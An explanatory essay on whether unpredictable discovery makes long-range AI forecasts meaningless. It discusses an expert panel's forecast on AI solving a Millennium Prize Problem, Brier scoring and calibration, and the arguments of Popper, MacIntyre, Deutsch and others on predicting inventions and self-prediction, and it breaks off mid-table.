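# Does the unpredictability of future technology make long-range forecasts of AI-driven change meaningless?

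## What is a long-range technology forecast, and what would make one meaningless?

A long-range technology forecast is a statement about what will be true of some technology, or of the people who live with it, ten or more years after the forecast is made. Governments, companies and charities use such forecasts to decide what to build, fund or regulate, and many current ones concern artificial intelligence (AI). An old objection to these forecasts starts from the fact that the technology of 2040 will depend partly on discoveries nobody has made yet. Some philosophers argue that nobody can predict a discovery in any detail without already having made it. If they are right, a forecast of what AI will do in fifteen years may be meaningless, not just inaccurate. People mean several different things by "meaningless", and these are easier to distinguish by looking at a real forecast.

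### A forecast from 2025

In the late summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 31 December 2040. These are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, offering $1 million for the solution of each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In that round, 277 experts took part (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert put the chance at 60% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), though a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

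The forecast includes an event, a date and a probability, but no proof, method or description of the machine. It is a capability forecast, which means it covers what a technology will be able to do but not how it will work.

The answer is "Yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution by AI, or by people who testify to substantial help from AI. "Substantial" means that most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important and probably could not have come about without the AI. If there is no credible report from the institute, the answer is "No". The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow it to consider a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally have accepted it.

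In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents found it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he worked out with Anthropic's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in computer-checked proof certified it the next day. In any ordinary sense the event has happened, fourteen years early. Yet nobody can score the forecast, because the two-year wait applies to OpenAI's solution like any other, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026).

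The same experts also gave odds for the end of 2027, and the answer to that version is now all but certain to be "No". Dan Mayland, a co-author of the panel study, anticipated this. He is a superforecaster, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland recounts finding the two-year rule and cutting his 2027 estimate to 2%, while giving 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% will earn a nearly perfect score because he read the prize rules carefully, which had very little to do with how good AI would be at mathematics.

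### Point forecasts, probabilities, conditions and stories

A point forecast is a single value or date. Before the 2026 proofs, 17 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered a similar question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and their median date was December 2035. That date alone doesn't show the range of dates they thought possible. They put a 26.5% chance on a date before 2030, within about five years of the question's opening, and a 7.3% chance on one after January 2070. The Metaculus question also differed from the panel's in requiring an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed journal, so "60% by 2040" and "December 2035" are forecasts of two different events.

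A probability forecast, like the panel's 60%, assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some condition is met, such as governments doubling their spending on AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers then revised, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials need more conditional forecasts. Knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives an official little idea whether a particular policy would change that chance. But nobody can check a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, for example if governments never double their spending.

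A scenario describes how things might go without assigning a probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) places scenario analysis outside both main families of forecasting, the statistical (which extends data) and the judgmental (which collects people's estimates). The LEAP panel received three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, and household robots can wash dishes and repair plumbing.

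A scenario becomes a forecast when someone assigns it a probability, and that step is easy to get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for the progress they had seen. Strictly speaking, the answers forecast a future opinion poll rather than AI progress itself. The Institute revised its report after critics objected to this framing, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

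### Scoring

To score a probability forecast of a yes/no event, write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and take the gap between forecast and outcome. The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o the outcome and N the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect, one is the worst possible, and lower is better. Suppose somebody makes three forecasts:

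| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The gaps sum to 0.41, and a third of that is about 0.14. A person who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 no matter what happens.

Squaring the gaps also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q, they should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q equals p, so announcing any other number makes the expected score worse. The second term remains even for an honest forecaster, and it is largest when p is 1/2.

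Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a forecaster says 70% and only 60% of the events happen, it takes roughly 80 settled questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The panel's single forecast of 60% will score 0.16 if the answer is "Yes" and 0.36 if it is "No", and neither score would show whether 60% was a sensible probability in 2025.

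Good calibration can also take no skill. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin tosses by saying 50% every time, as the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy notes in a review of long-range forecasting. To show skill, a forecast must therefore beat a simple rule called a baseline. This is usually "no change", "the trend continues", or the base rate, which is how often the event happened in a set of similar past cases (the reference class).

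Meteorologists learned this after J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts in 1884. Each forecast predicted "tornado" or "no tornado" for a district of the central or eastern United States. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996) calculates in *The Finley Affair* that 96.6% of them were correct. Within two months of Finley's publication, a critic, G. K. Gilbert, had noticed that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

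Finley did have some ability to predict tornadoes. Of 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were right. Tornadoes struck on only 51 occasions, so 100 warnings issued at random would have been right about twice. Finley therefore caught about fifteen times as many tornadoes as chance would have, even though a rule that required no meteorology got a higher percentage of all forecasts right. Whether a forecaster has skill depends on the baseline and the score, so both need to be chosen before anyone looks at the results.

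The three-forecast example shows the same thing on a small scale. The forecaster's error is about 45% lower than that of a constant forecast of 0.5. If the baseline is instead a constant one in three, the share of the three events that occurred, its score drops to 0.22 and the forecaster's improvement falls below 40%.

### Risk, uncertainty and the possibility nobody listed

The baseline for the Millennium Prize question depends on whether one counts from the creation of the prize or from when the problems were posed. Mathematicians had solved one problem in the 25 years since the prize was created, a rate that implies roughly a 45% chance of another solution between 2025 and 2040. Mayland rejected that rate because the problems are far older than the prize, about a century old on average by Mayland's reckoning. Seven problems open for a century each make 700 problem-years with one solution,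 which implies about a 12% chance of a solution to any of the remaining six over the same period. Both estimates cover a solution by anybody, with or without AI.

The economist Frank Knight gave this difficulty its standard name, "uncertainty", in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He kept the word "risk" for cases where frequencies exist. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary business cost. Uncertainty covers cases so unlike one another that no frequency applies. Many statisticians have never accepted so sharp a distinction. A person who would take a bet at one price and refuse it at another is acting on a probability, whether or not it is based on a frequency. The panel's 60% is a probability of this kind, a degree of belief. It may still be a good estimate, and someone who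 gives hundreds of such estimates can be well or badly calibrated.

An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from the forecaster's list. Under Knightian uncertainty, a forecaster can at least name the event and give it an unreliable probability, but an unknown unknown can't be given one at all. A yes/no question still covers every outcome, since "No" includes everything that is not "Yes", but a list of three scenarios can easily omit the future that arrives. The prize rules are close to an example. They allow for an award to one person, a split among several, or no award, but make no obvious provision for a machine solver. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the Clay Institute's president, who told the BBC, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." The example is imperfect because whoever drafted the rules had surely heard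 of AI.

### What "meaningless" might mean

In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished a weather forecast's consistency (whether it matches what the forecaster thinks), its quality (whether it matches what happens) and its value (whether it helps anyone make better decisions). Quality and value apply directly to long-range technology forecasts. But technology forecasters first have to settle what their terms mean, which meteorologists seldom have to do with a word like "rain".

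One charge is that a long-range forecast has no definite content. A fair test is whether two people who knew every fact about the world of 2040 could still disagree over whether the forecast had come true. We can apply this test before 2040 by examining the forecast's wording. The panel's Millennium question, including its small print, does fairly well. The Institute also asked the panel a question that does poorly: how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale from "technology of the month" to an epoch-defining event. The experts gave a 32% chance to "technology of the millennium" or higher. That figure looks as exact as the 60%, but the Institute stated in the question itself that it would never resolve it, because the matter is "inherently subjective".

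Loose definitions cause a similar problem, even when each version of the question is clear. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A newspaper could call either of them "human-level AI". Many old forecasts are even vaguer. The philosophers' argument about future discoveries is the most radical form of the charge that forecasts are meaningless, because clearer wording would not help if the ideas a forecast needs do not exist yet.

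Another objection is that long-range forecasts show no skill. A forecast may be definite and still do no better than a coin flip, a base rate or simply extrapolating a trend. Testing this requires a record of many forecasts with probabilities attached, old enough to have come due, and a baseline for the same questions. A famous success or failure proves little, because people remember it for being unusual. Open Philanthropy looked for such records and found that most past forecasting exercises allowed no comparison with a baseline.

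The remaining objection is that such forecasts don't help anyone decide what to do. Judging it requires knowing the options, the downsides of each, and whether any believable change in the forecast would change the choice. A forecast's usefulness doesn't depend only on its accuracy. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but useless. It also describes a model that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast scores badly but would help a forecaster write a public warning. Whether the experts' disagreement about the Millennium problems mattered also depended on the decision being made. A university that would rethink its doctoral training in mathematics at any chance above 10% didn't need to know whether 30% or 81% was nearer the truth, but an investor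 offered even odds on the result did.

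## Why might predicting an invention require having already made it?

The best-known argument that nobody can forecast discoveries comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science who had politics in mind. Popper was briefly a Marxist in his teens, and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 turned his writing towards political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He opposed what he called historicism, the view that social science exists mainly to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. According to O'Hear's *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2024), historicists thought that knowing the law of a society's development justified large-scale political action to clear obstacles to that development, and Popper wanted to remove that justification.

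Popper's essays of 1944 and 1945 had criticised historicism as a method. In the preface to the book version, *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown that nobody can predict the course of history "for strictly logical reasons". Vaden Masrani quotes the argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. It has five statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
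2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no social science that predicts history in the way that theoretical physics predicts physical events.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Popper called the second statement the decisive one and found it convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow."

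He also conceded that economists and others can still predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. The argument therefore applies more to some forecasts than to others. Everyone who will be 80 years old in 2040 is already alive, so new knowledge can have only a limited effect on their number, whereas what AI will be able to do in 2040 depends almost entirely on new knowledge. Conditional forecasts don't help AI forecasters much if the condition has to be that nobody discovers anything important in the meantime.

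### The Stone Age forecaster

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned Popper's second statement into a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops, aghast at realizing that nobody else can invent the wheel now, having just invented it by describing it.

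MacIntyre concluded that it makes no sense to speak of predicting a radical conceptual innovation, meaning a discovery or invention that brings ideas nobody had before. He listed such innovation as one of four sources of unpredictability, alongside choices people have not yet made, the guessing and counter-guessing of people trying to outwit each other, and accident. He also listed many things about society that people can predict, such as more colds in winter.

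The forecast in MacIntyre's story was that somebody would invent the wheel within ten years. If describing the wheel counts as inventing it, the forecast came true as soon as the forecaster explained what a wheel was. At most, MacIntyre has shown that an invention is no longer in the future once the forecaster has explained it, not that a forecast of an invention must be false.

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb gives a version that is more about engineering. Forecasters need to know about technologies that people will discover in the future, but this knowledge would "almost automatically" allow people to start developing those technologies right away. He concludes that we do not know what we will know. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb supports this with a rule from probability theory called the law of iterated expectations. If X is some uncertain quantity, then

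E[X] = E[ E[X | new information] ]

Under the law of iterated expectations, today's expectation of X equals today's expectation of what one will expect X to be after learning more. So someone who knows today that next year's evidence will persuade them should already be persuaded.

This rule is a precise version of Popper's remark about anticipating tomorrow's knowledge, and it permits more than Taleb's use of it suggests. An expert who answered 60% to the panel's Millennium question will put the chance at either 100% or 0% once the question is settled. The expert now gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so the average of the possible later estimates is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%. The rule therefore allows the expert to forecast 60%, as long as they don't know which way their opinion will move.

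### Two meanings of "describe"

MacIntyre and Taleb share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To forecast a technology, one must describe it.
2. To describe a technology fully is to know how to make it.
3. If people already know how to make something, it is not a future invention.
4. So nobody can forecast a future invention.

The argument uses "describe" in two senses. It first says that forecasting a technology requires describing it, which is true if describing means saying enough for people to recognise the technology when it arrives. It then says that describing a technology amounts to knowing how to make it. A description that specified every working part would come close to that, but forecasters don't need so much detail. The argument works only if "describe" has the same meaning in both premises, and neither meaning makes both true.

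A mathematical proof can be described exactly before anyone has found it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a finite series of steps, each following agreed rules, that ends in a statement Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859. This description is so exact that a computer can check whether a candidate proof fits it. By 2025 mathematicians had had such a description for about a century but had not found a proof. Someone who forecast then that a proof would exist by 2040 knew exactly what they were predicting without knowing how the proof would go.

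People can describe an invention in detail without knowing how to make it. Engineers have known for decades what a space elevator would look like (a cable running from the Earth's surface to far above it), but nobody can manufacture a long enough cable of the necessary strength. Taleb partly acknowledges this, since he says only that people could *start* developing a technology they knew about, and finishing it may take decades. The wheel suits MacIntyre's purpose because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it.

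Popper's remark about what we shall know tomorrow depends on the word "know" in a similar way. In his own philosophy of science, researchers guess at a theory and then try to refute it, so somebody can state the content of a discovery before anyone has good evidence for it. The physicist David Deutsch gives an example in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker. When Jules Verne wrote *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, around 1870, nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne argued that there must be a continent there, as was later discovered, because icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and the south had far more icebergs than the north.

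The argument does hold in a narrower form: nobody can forecast something in terms of a concept that nobody has. MacIntyre's forecaster could have said, without mentioning hubs or spokes, that one person would someday haul a load that then took four people. But no one in the Stone Age could have forecast computer viruses, or even asked about them. Every forecaster's list omits such unknown unknowns, which may make the list a poor guide to the future but doesn't make the forecasts on it contradictory or empty.

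### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch follows Popper but allows some claims about the distant future. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because they can explain it. But as Deutsch told Walker, the prediction holds only if nothing intervenes, and people might one day learn how to move Mars and want to do so.

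Deutsch illustrates the limits of prediction by imagining someone in 1900 forecasting the future of energy. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy, so nobody could have included nuclear power in a forecast. Deutsch then supposes that the forecaster had somehow known about it. The forecaster might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere, since nuclear power would replace much of the coal and oil by mid-century. That would also have been wrong, because the forecaster would not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy.

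Deutsch extends the argument in Popper's preface to probabilities. The blogger noah, in *The Unknowable Future*, quotes his claim that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", of a process that new knowledge will significantly affect. The odds in Russian roulette follow from how the gun works and the known numbers of chambers and bullets, but nobody knows the equivalent of the number of chambers for a discovery. Deutsch therefore accepts estimates of the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's rough estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe (one that kills off humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) in the next hundred years.

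The history of Fermat's Last Theorem seems to support him. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles had almost given up on repairing a gap in his proof. While taking a last look at why his approach had failed, he saw how to make it work. Nobody was better placed to judge his chances of repairing the proof, and he would presumably have put them very low.

But a low estimate for something that then happens doesn't show that no sensible estimate was possible. Deutsch is right that no theory of discovery produces the panel's 60%, but forecasters who give many such numbers can still turn out to be well calibrated without one. Deutsch could answer that a good record is no reason to trust the next forecast, because he rejects inference from past cases to future ones. That seems too strong, because it would also stop a doctor from relying on the survival rate for a disease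 that nobody understands.

It is also hard to tell where Deutsch draws the line between prophecy and acceptable conjecture. Walker asked him about a passage in his book on people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that saying people will solve the problem within some number of years would be prophecy, and a mistake. He would accept "I expect this to happen" as a personal conjecture, based on the fact that no known law of physics limits the human lifespan. One could reword most AI forecasts the same way, and a probability of 60% already looks more like "I expect" than "it will happen". Deutsch also praises the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which forecast the fate of a whole society more than a decade ahead, for giving explanatory arguments that the Soviet system would collapse.

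If Popper and Deutsch are right, their arguments apply equally to people who expect few discoveries. As noah recounts, the physicist Albert Michelson declared in 1894 that physicists had already found all of the more important fundamental laws. He was predicting that knowledge would grow very little, but quantum mechanics and relativity soon followed. So someone who dismisses AI forecasts because discoveries are unpredictable can't assume that the world of 2040 will look much like the present.

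### From unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history

Some critics think Popper's second statement is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that by "future knowledge" he means knowledge that people will have later and nobody has now. It follows trivially that nobody has any of it now, but not that there will be any, or that people can't correctly predict what scientists will accept in 2040. A correct prediction would fall outside the definition. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

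The objection succeeds, but Popper's second statement still holds as a well-supported generalisation about history, which is less than he claimed. Mises Wire accepts that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount of knowledge, and expects this to continue. A generalisation can have exceptions, however. Some discoveries may surprise everybody while others arrive roughly when specialists expect them, and a forecaster can't tell by logic alone which kind the next one will be.

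The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against several critics in 2004, but concluded that Popper's argument rests on a weak form of historicism. The first statement suggests how. The argument applies to the future only if knowledge continues to shape history, and the claim that it will is itself a long-range forecast, based mainly on the fact that knowledge shaped history in the past.

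Peter Urbach concluded in 1978 that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. In this one, Popper reasons that history depends on knowledge and nobody can predict knowledge, so nobody can predict history. That conclusion doesn't follow. A casino's takings depend on spins of the roulette wheel that nobody can predict, but its total takings over many bets are predictable. On a wheel with 37 numbers, the house keeps on average 1/37 of every dollar that players bet on red, so a million separate one-dollar bets will bring it about $27,000, give or take about $1,000.

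A casino can forecast its takings for the year because its bets are numerous, small and independent. Nobody could forecast them if one bet were larger than all the others combined, and Taleb thinks history is like that. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he argues that a small number of rare and extreme events explain almost everything, so people who can't predict those events can't predict history.

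Which picture fits depends on what is being forecast. Thousands of inventions contribute to a country's average income, so a forecaster can miss most of them without going far wrong. The outcome of a war can be harder to forecast because a single invention may decide it. An outcome is also easier to forecast if several different discoveries could bring it about. For example, a panelist forecasting that AI would help solve a Millennium problem didn't need to know which of the six problems still open in 2025 would be solved, or by which method.

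Deutsch's energy example fits neither picture neatly. Someone in 1900 who had never imagined nuclear power and expected people to burn more coal and oil would have been right that carbon dioxide would build up, while a forecaster who knew about nuclear power would have got it wrong. Perhaps the first forecaster would only have been lucky, but an unforeseen invention can matter less than expected for a particular forecast. Popper's third statement allows for this only if read together with his concession about degree.

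How serious the argument is for social science also depends on what one wants from the field. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who examined scientific innovation and the limits of social prediction in 1993, holds that new claims to scientific knowledge must survive tests of predictive success. On that view, unpredictable inventions are a serious problem because they can spoil the long-run tests a theory of society would have to pass. Popper himself was content with a social science that tests its theories on conditional predictions.

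### Can a machine predict its own results?

Popper supported the argument in the preface with a set of formal arguments, published in 1950, and a fuller proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he credits the technique to a personal communication from the computer science pioneer Alan Turing. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist, a calculating machine or a whole society of scientists, can predict all of its own future results by scientific methods.

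A computer asked to predict its own output would face the same difficulty as the Stone Age forecaster in MacIntyre's wheel example. In this thought experiment, the computer knows its own design, its present state and the laws of physics. At noon, somebody asks it to predict the result it will print at one o'clock, when it finishes an hour-long calculation. If it does the calculation, it gets the answer at one o'clock, which is too late for a prediction. If it finds a shortcut and gets the answer at ten past twelve, it already has the result, which is therefore no longer a future one.

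A complete self-prediction would also have to describe itself, because the computer's state at half past twelve includes its memory, and its memory contains the prediction. That description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Popper used arguments of roughly this kind in 1950, along with one based on Kurt Gödel's proof that certain mathematical systems can't settle every question that can be posed in them.

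Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find Popper's 1950 arguments interesting but not fully convincing. They argue that the problem about self-description concerns the limited capacity of a physical machine, and they want to know whether prediction could fail even without such limits. In Popper's Gödel argument, a computer tries to predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain undecidable question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a better computer that responds to all mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

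Turing's work on computation suggests a cleaner proof. Suppose a program P could read any other program and always correctly predict whether it would print 0 or 1. A programmer could then write a program D that gives its own text to P and prints the opposite of P's prediction. P would be wrong about D, so no program can correctly predict the output of every program.

### The lamp that does the opposite

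Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes a device that does in hardware what D does in software. It has a red bulb and a green bulb, and a button of each colour. A predictor who knows everything about the universe has to say which bulb will light up at a certain time by pressing the button of the same colour. But each button lights the bulb of the other colour, so the predictor can't give a correct answer, even knowing how the device is wired.

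Rummens and Cuypers put cases like this into equations. Let P be the prediction and A the outcome, with 0 for red and 1 for green. A correct prediction requires

P = A

and the wiring ensures that

A = 1 − P

Together these give P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The philosopher Michael Scriven started a debate about such cases in 1965. He imagined someone who wants to defy a prediction and has the same information and reasoning power as the predictor, and so can work out the prediction without being told. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Others replied that the outcome depends on who calculates faster, since a faster predictor could take the defiance into account. Rummens and Cuypers answer that this only works if the predictor can keep revising until the last moment, when the other person has no time left to react. A real prediction has to be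 ready at a definite earlier time, so calculating faster doesn't help.

They also think Scriven drew the wrong conclusion because he confused what follows from the information with what someone involved in the situation can announce without changing the outcome. Suppose the predictor gives up and presses red by default. An observer outside the physical universe, who can't disturb anything in it, could work out from the laws of nature that the predictor will press red and that the green bulb will light. For Syrakos's lamp, an ordinary bystander who doesn't touch the device can tell which bulb will light by watching which button the predictor presses.

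Syrakos goes further and argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether the universe is deterministic or whether people have free will, though several philosophers have used it in those debates. Without the word "predict", the instruction is to make the green bulb light by pressing the green button, or the red bulb by pressing the red button. This is impossible simply because of the wiring. Syrakos accepts, however, that no physical system can predict itself perfectly.

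Some forecasts about society can prevent the events they predict. Taleb argues in *On the Plumage of Birds* that if people had thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 reasonably conceivable the day before, airliners would have had locked bulletproof doors and the attacks would not have taken place. A convincing public warning would therefore have proved false. A forecast that some AI system will cause a disaster could also prove false if it leads people to take precautions.

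Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in suggesting that a correct prediction will generally be impossible when the outcome depends on the prediction. With two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, there are only four ways to react to a prediction: ignore it and choose 0, ignore it and choose 1, obey it, or defy it. A correct prediction is impossible only in the last case.

Allowing the prediction to be a probability helps even more. The equation P = 1 − P has a solution, one half, if P can be a fraction. Suppose the lamp has a dial instead of buttons. The predictor uses it to set a probability p that the green bulb will light, and the device then lights the bulb with probability 1 − p. Setting the dial to 0.5 gives a correct probability. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed more generally that if people's reactions change smoothly with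 the published forecast, at least one forecast remains correct after people have reacted to it.

Imagine, for instance, that an accident has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a warning, and that publishing a probability p leads people to take precautions that lower the chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. The forecaster needs a number that satisfies

p = 0.6 − 0.5p

and the solution is p = 0.4. Publishing 40% lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.2, which is 40%. The forecaster has to know how people will react, which is a lot to ask, but no contradiction stands in the way.

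Accurate forecasting can still be impossible if the outcome changes abruptly in response to the forecast. If the device always lights the red bulb when the dial is at 0.5 or above, and the green one when it is below, no setting gives the right probability. The best possible Brier score is then 0.25, which a person would also get by answering 0.5 to every question.

### One guaranteed mistake

The physicist David Wolpert proves more generally, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, that no physical computer can correctly predict the future state of every system outside itself before it happens, even given a description of the system. The theorem doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or infinite systems. It holds even if the computer is infinitely fast, includes human beings, or has been given the right answer in advance. Wolpert assumes that the universe could contain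 a second computer as powerful as the first, which is surely true of any computer people will build.

The proof is a physical version of the liar paradox, and a simple case shows the idea. Take two computers that answer yes-or-no questions about the future. Ask computer A, "Will B answer yes?" Ask computer B, "Will A answer no?" If A is right, the two answers match. If B is right, they differ. So they can't both be right:

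| A's answer | B's answer | Who is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B |
| Yes | No | A |
| No | Yes | A |
| No | No | B |

Exactly one of the computers makes a mistake, however good they are, but both could answer every other question correctly. A computer could answer 999 questions out of 1,000 correctly, better than any forecaster in history, and still be consistent with Wolpert's theorem.

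Popper's proof and program D rule out a predictor that is always right about everything, including its own future results. No serious technology forecaster claims to be one. Forecasters who cover only some questions, or who give probabilities, don't need that ability.

Forecasting is also easier from outside the thing being forecast, though this helps less here than it does with the lamp. Rummens and Cuypers point out that astronomers can ignore the effect of their calculations on Jupiter's orbit. Scientists who forecast the progress of science are part of what they are forecasting, and their forecasts influence which projects get money. One mathematician can forecast another's work without doing it, but there is no one outside science to forecast science as a whole.

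Deadlines remove another difficulty. Syrakos notes that some of the best-known limits on computation concern what a program will *ever* do, given unlimited time. He imagines somebody simulating a person's future to find out whether that person will ever discover a general solution to the Navier–Stokes equations. If the person hasn't found one after 50 simulated years, the simulation has to continue to 100, and then to 1,000, and it can never rule out a later discovery. With a fixed end date the question has a definite answer, though the simulation might not produce it until after that date. The panel's Millennium question had such a date, and its yes-or-no answer was a single bit, while a file containing the proof itself could run to millions of bits.

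## How much can be said about a technology before it exists?

MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster ended up inventing the wheel instead of predicting it, because he described it down to its hub and spokes. Few forecasters go into that much detail. A future technology can be described at four levels: the function people want, the performance the technology will reach, the physical principle it will use, or the working design.

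Around 1930, military planners wanted warning of approaching bombers, the function that radar later served. A requirement for warning at 100 miles also specifies the performance. The principle of radar is to send out radio waves and pick up their echoes from aircraft. A working design describes the transmitter, aerials and receiver in enough detail for engineers to build them. Armies at the time listened for aircraft engines, so a general who forecast that his successors would detect bombers 100 miles away would have been forecasting radar without knowing how it worked.

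In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) distinguishes an effect, such as metal objects reflecting radio waves, from a principle, the idea of using an effect for some purpose. He counts a technology as radically new only if it uses a new principle to achieve its purpose. By that definition, the general has forecast a new technology without having the idea that makes it new.

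Someone who knows the principle of an invention is still a long way from having the invention, and only someone with a working design comes close. A jet engine pushes an aircraft forwards by throwing gas backwards. To do this it needs a compressor, which needs one mechanism to adjust the angle of its vanes and another to stop the compressed air from surging back out. The turbine needs a system for cooling its blades. Every such part, as Arthur points out, is a small technology with its own principle. The parts can go five or six layers deep, and solving one problem often creates others.

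### The height of a tree

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that, other things being equal, the more detailed a forecast of science is, the less sure of it people can be. In his example, someone who guesses that a tree is around 25 feet tall may be quite sure that its height is between 20 and 30 feet, virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35 feet, and completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards. If errors in such guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 feet, the first range has about a 68% chance of containing the true height and the second about 95%.

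The same arithmetic applies to the four grades, because each added detail could be wrong. Suppose a forecaster in 1930 gave a 60% chance that armies would be able to detect bombers at 100 miles by 1945. If they thought it 50% likely that a successful method would use radio, their chance for long-range detection by radio would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If they then gave one particular radio design a 10% chance of being the right one, their chance for long-range detection by that design would be 3%.

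A more precise claim is less certain only if other things are equal. Someone who measures the tree can be both more precise and more certain about it, and learning more about a technology can improve a forecast in the same way.

Rescher also claimed that nobody can foresee even the questions future scientists will ask, because those questions depend on concepts that don't exist yet. The ancients knew swords well but could not have asked whether a sword conducts electricity. He seems right about many scientific questions, though not all. People wondered what keeps the Sun hot long before the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars turn hydrogen into helium. Practical goals last even longer, and people wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone had an aircraft. Rescher's position allows forecasts of this kind. He saw no inherent problem in predicting that scientists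 will make a certain discovery, and he was confident that future science would control nature better than today's, but he thought nobody could know how.

### Inventions that people described early

Scientists and engineers described several important technologies decades before anybody built them:

| Technology | Early description | First working example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, 1903: rockets burning liquid fuel can go fast enough | 1944, first rocket in space | 41 years |
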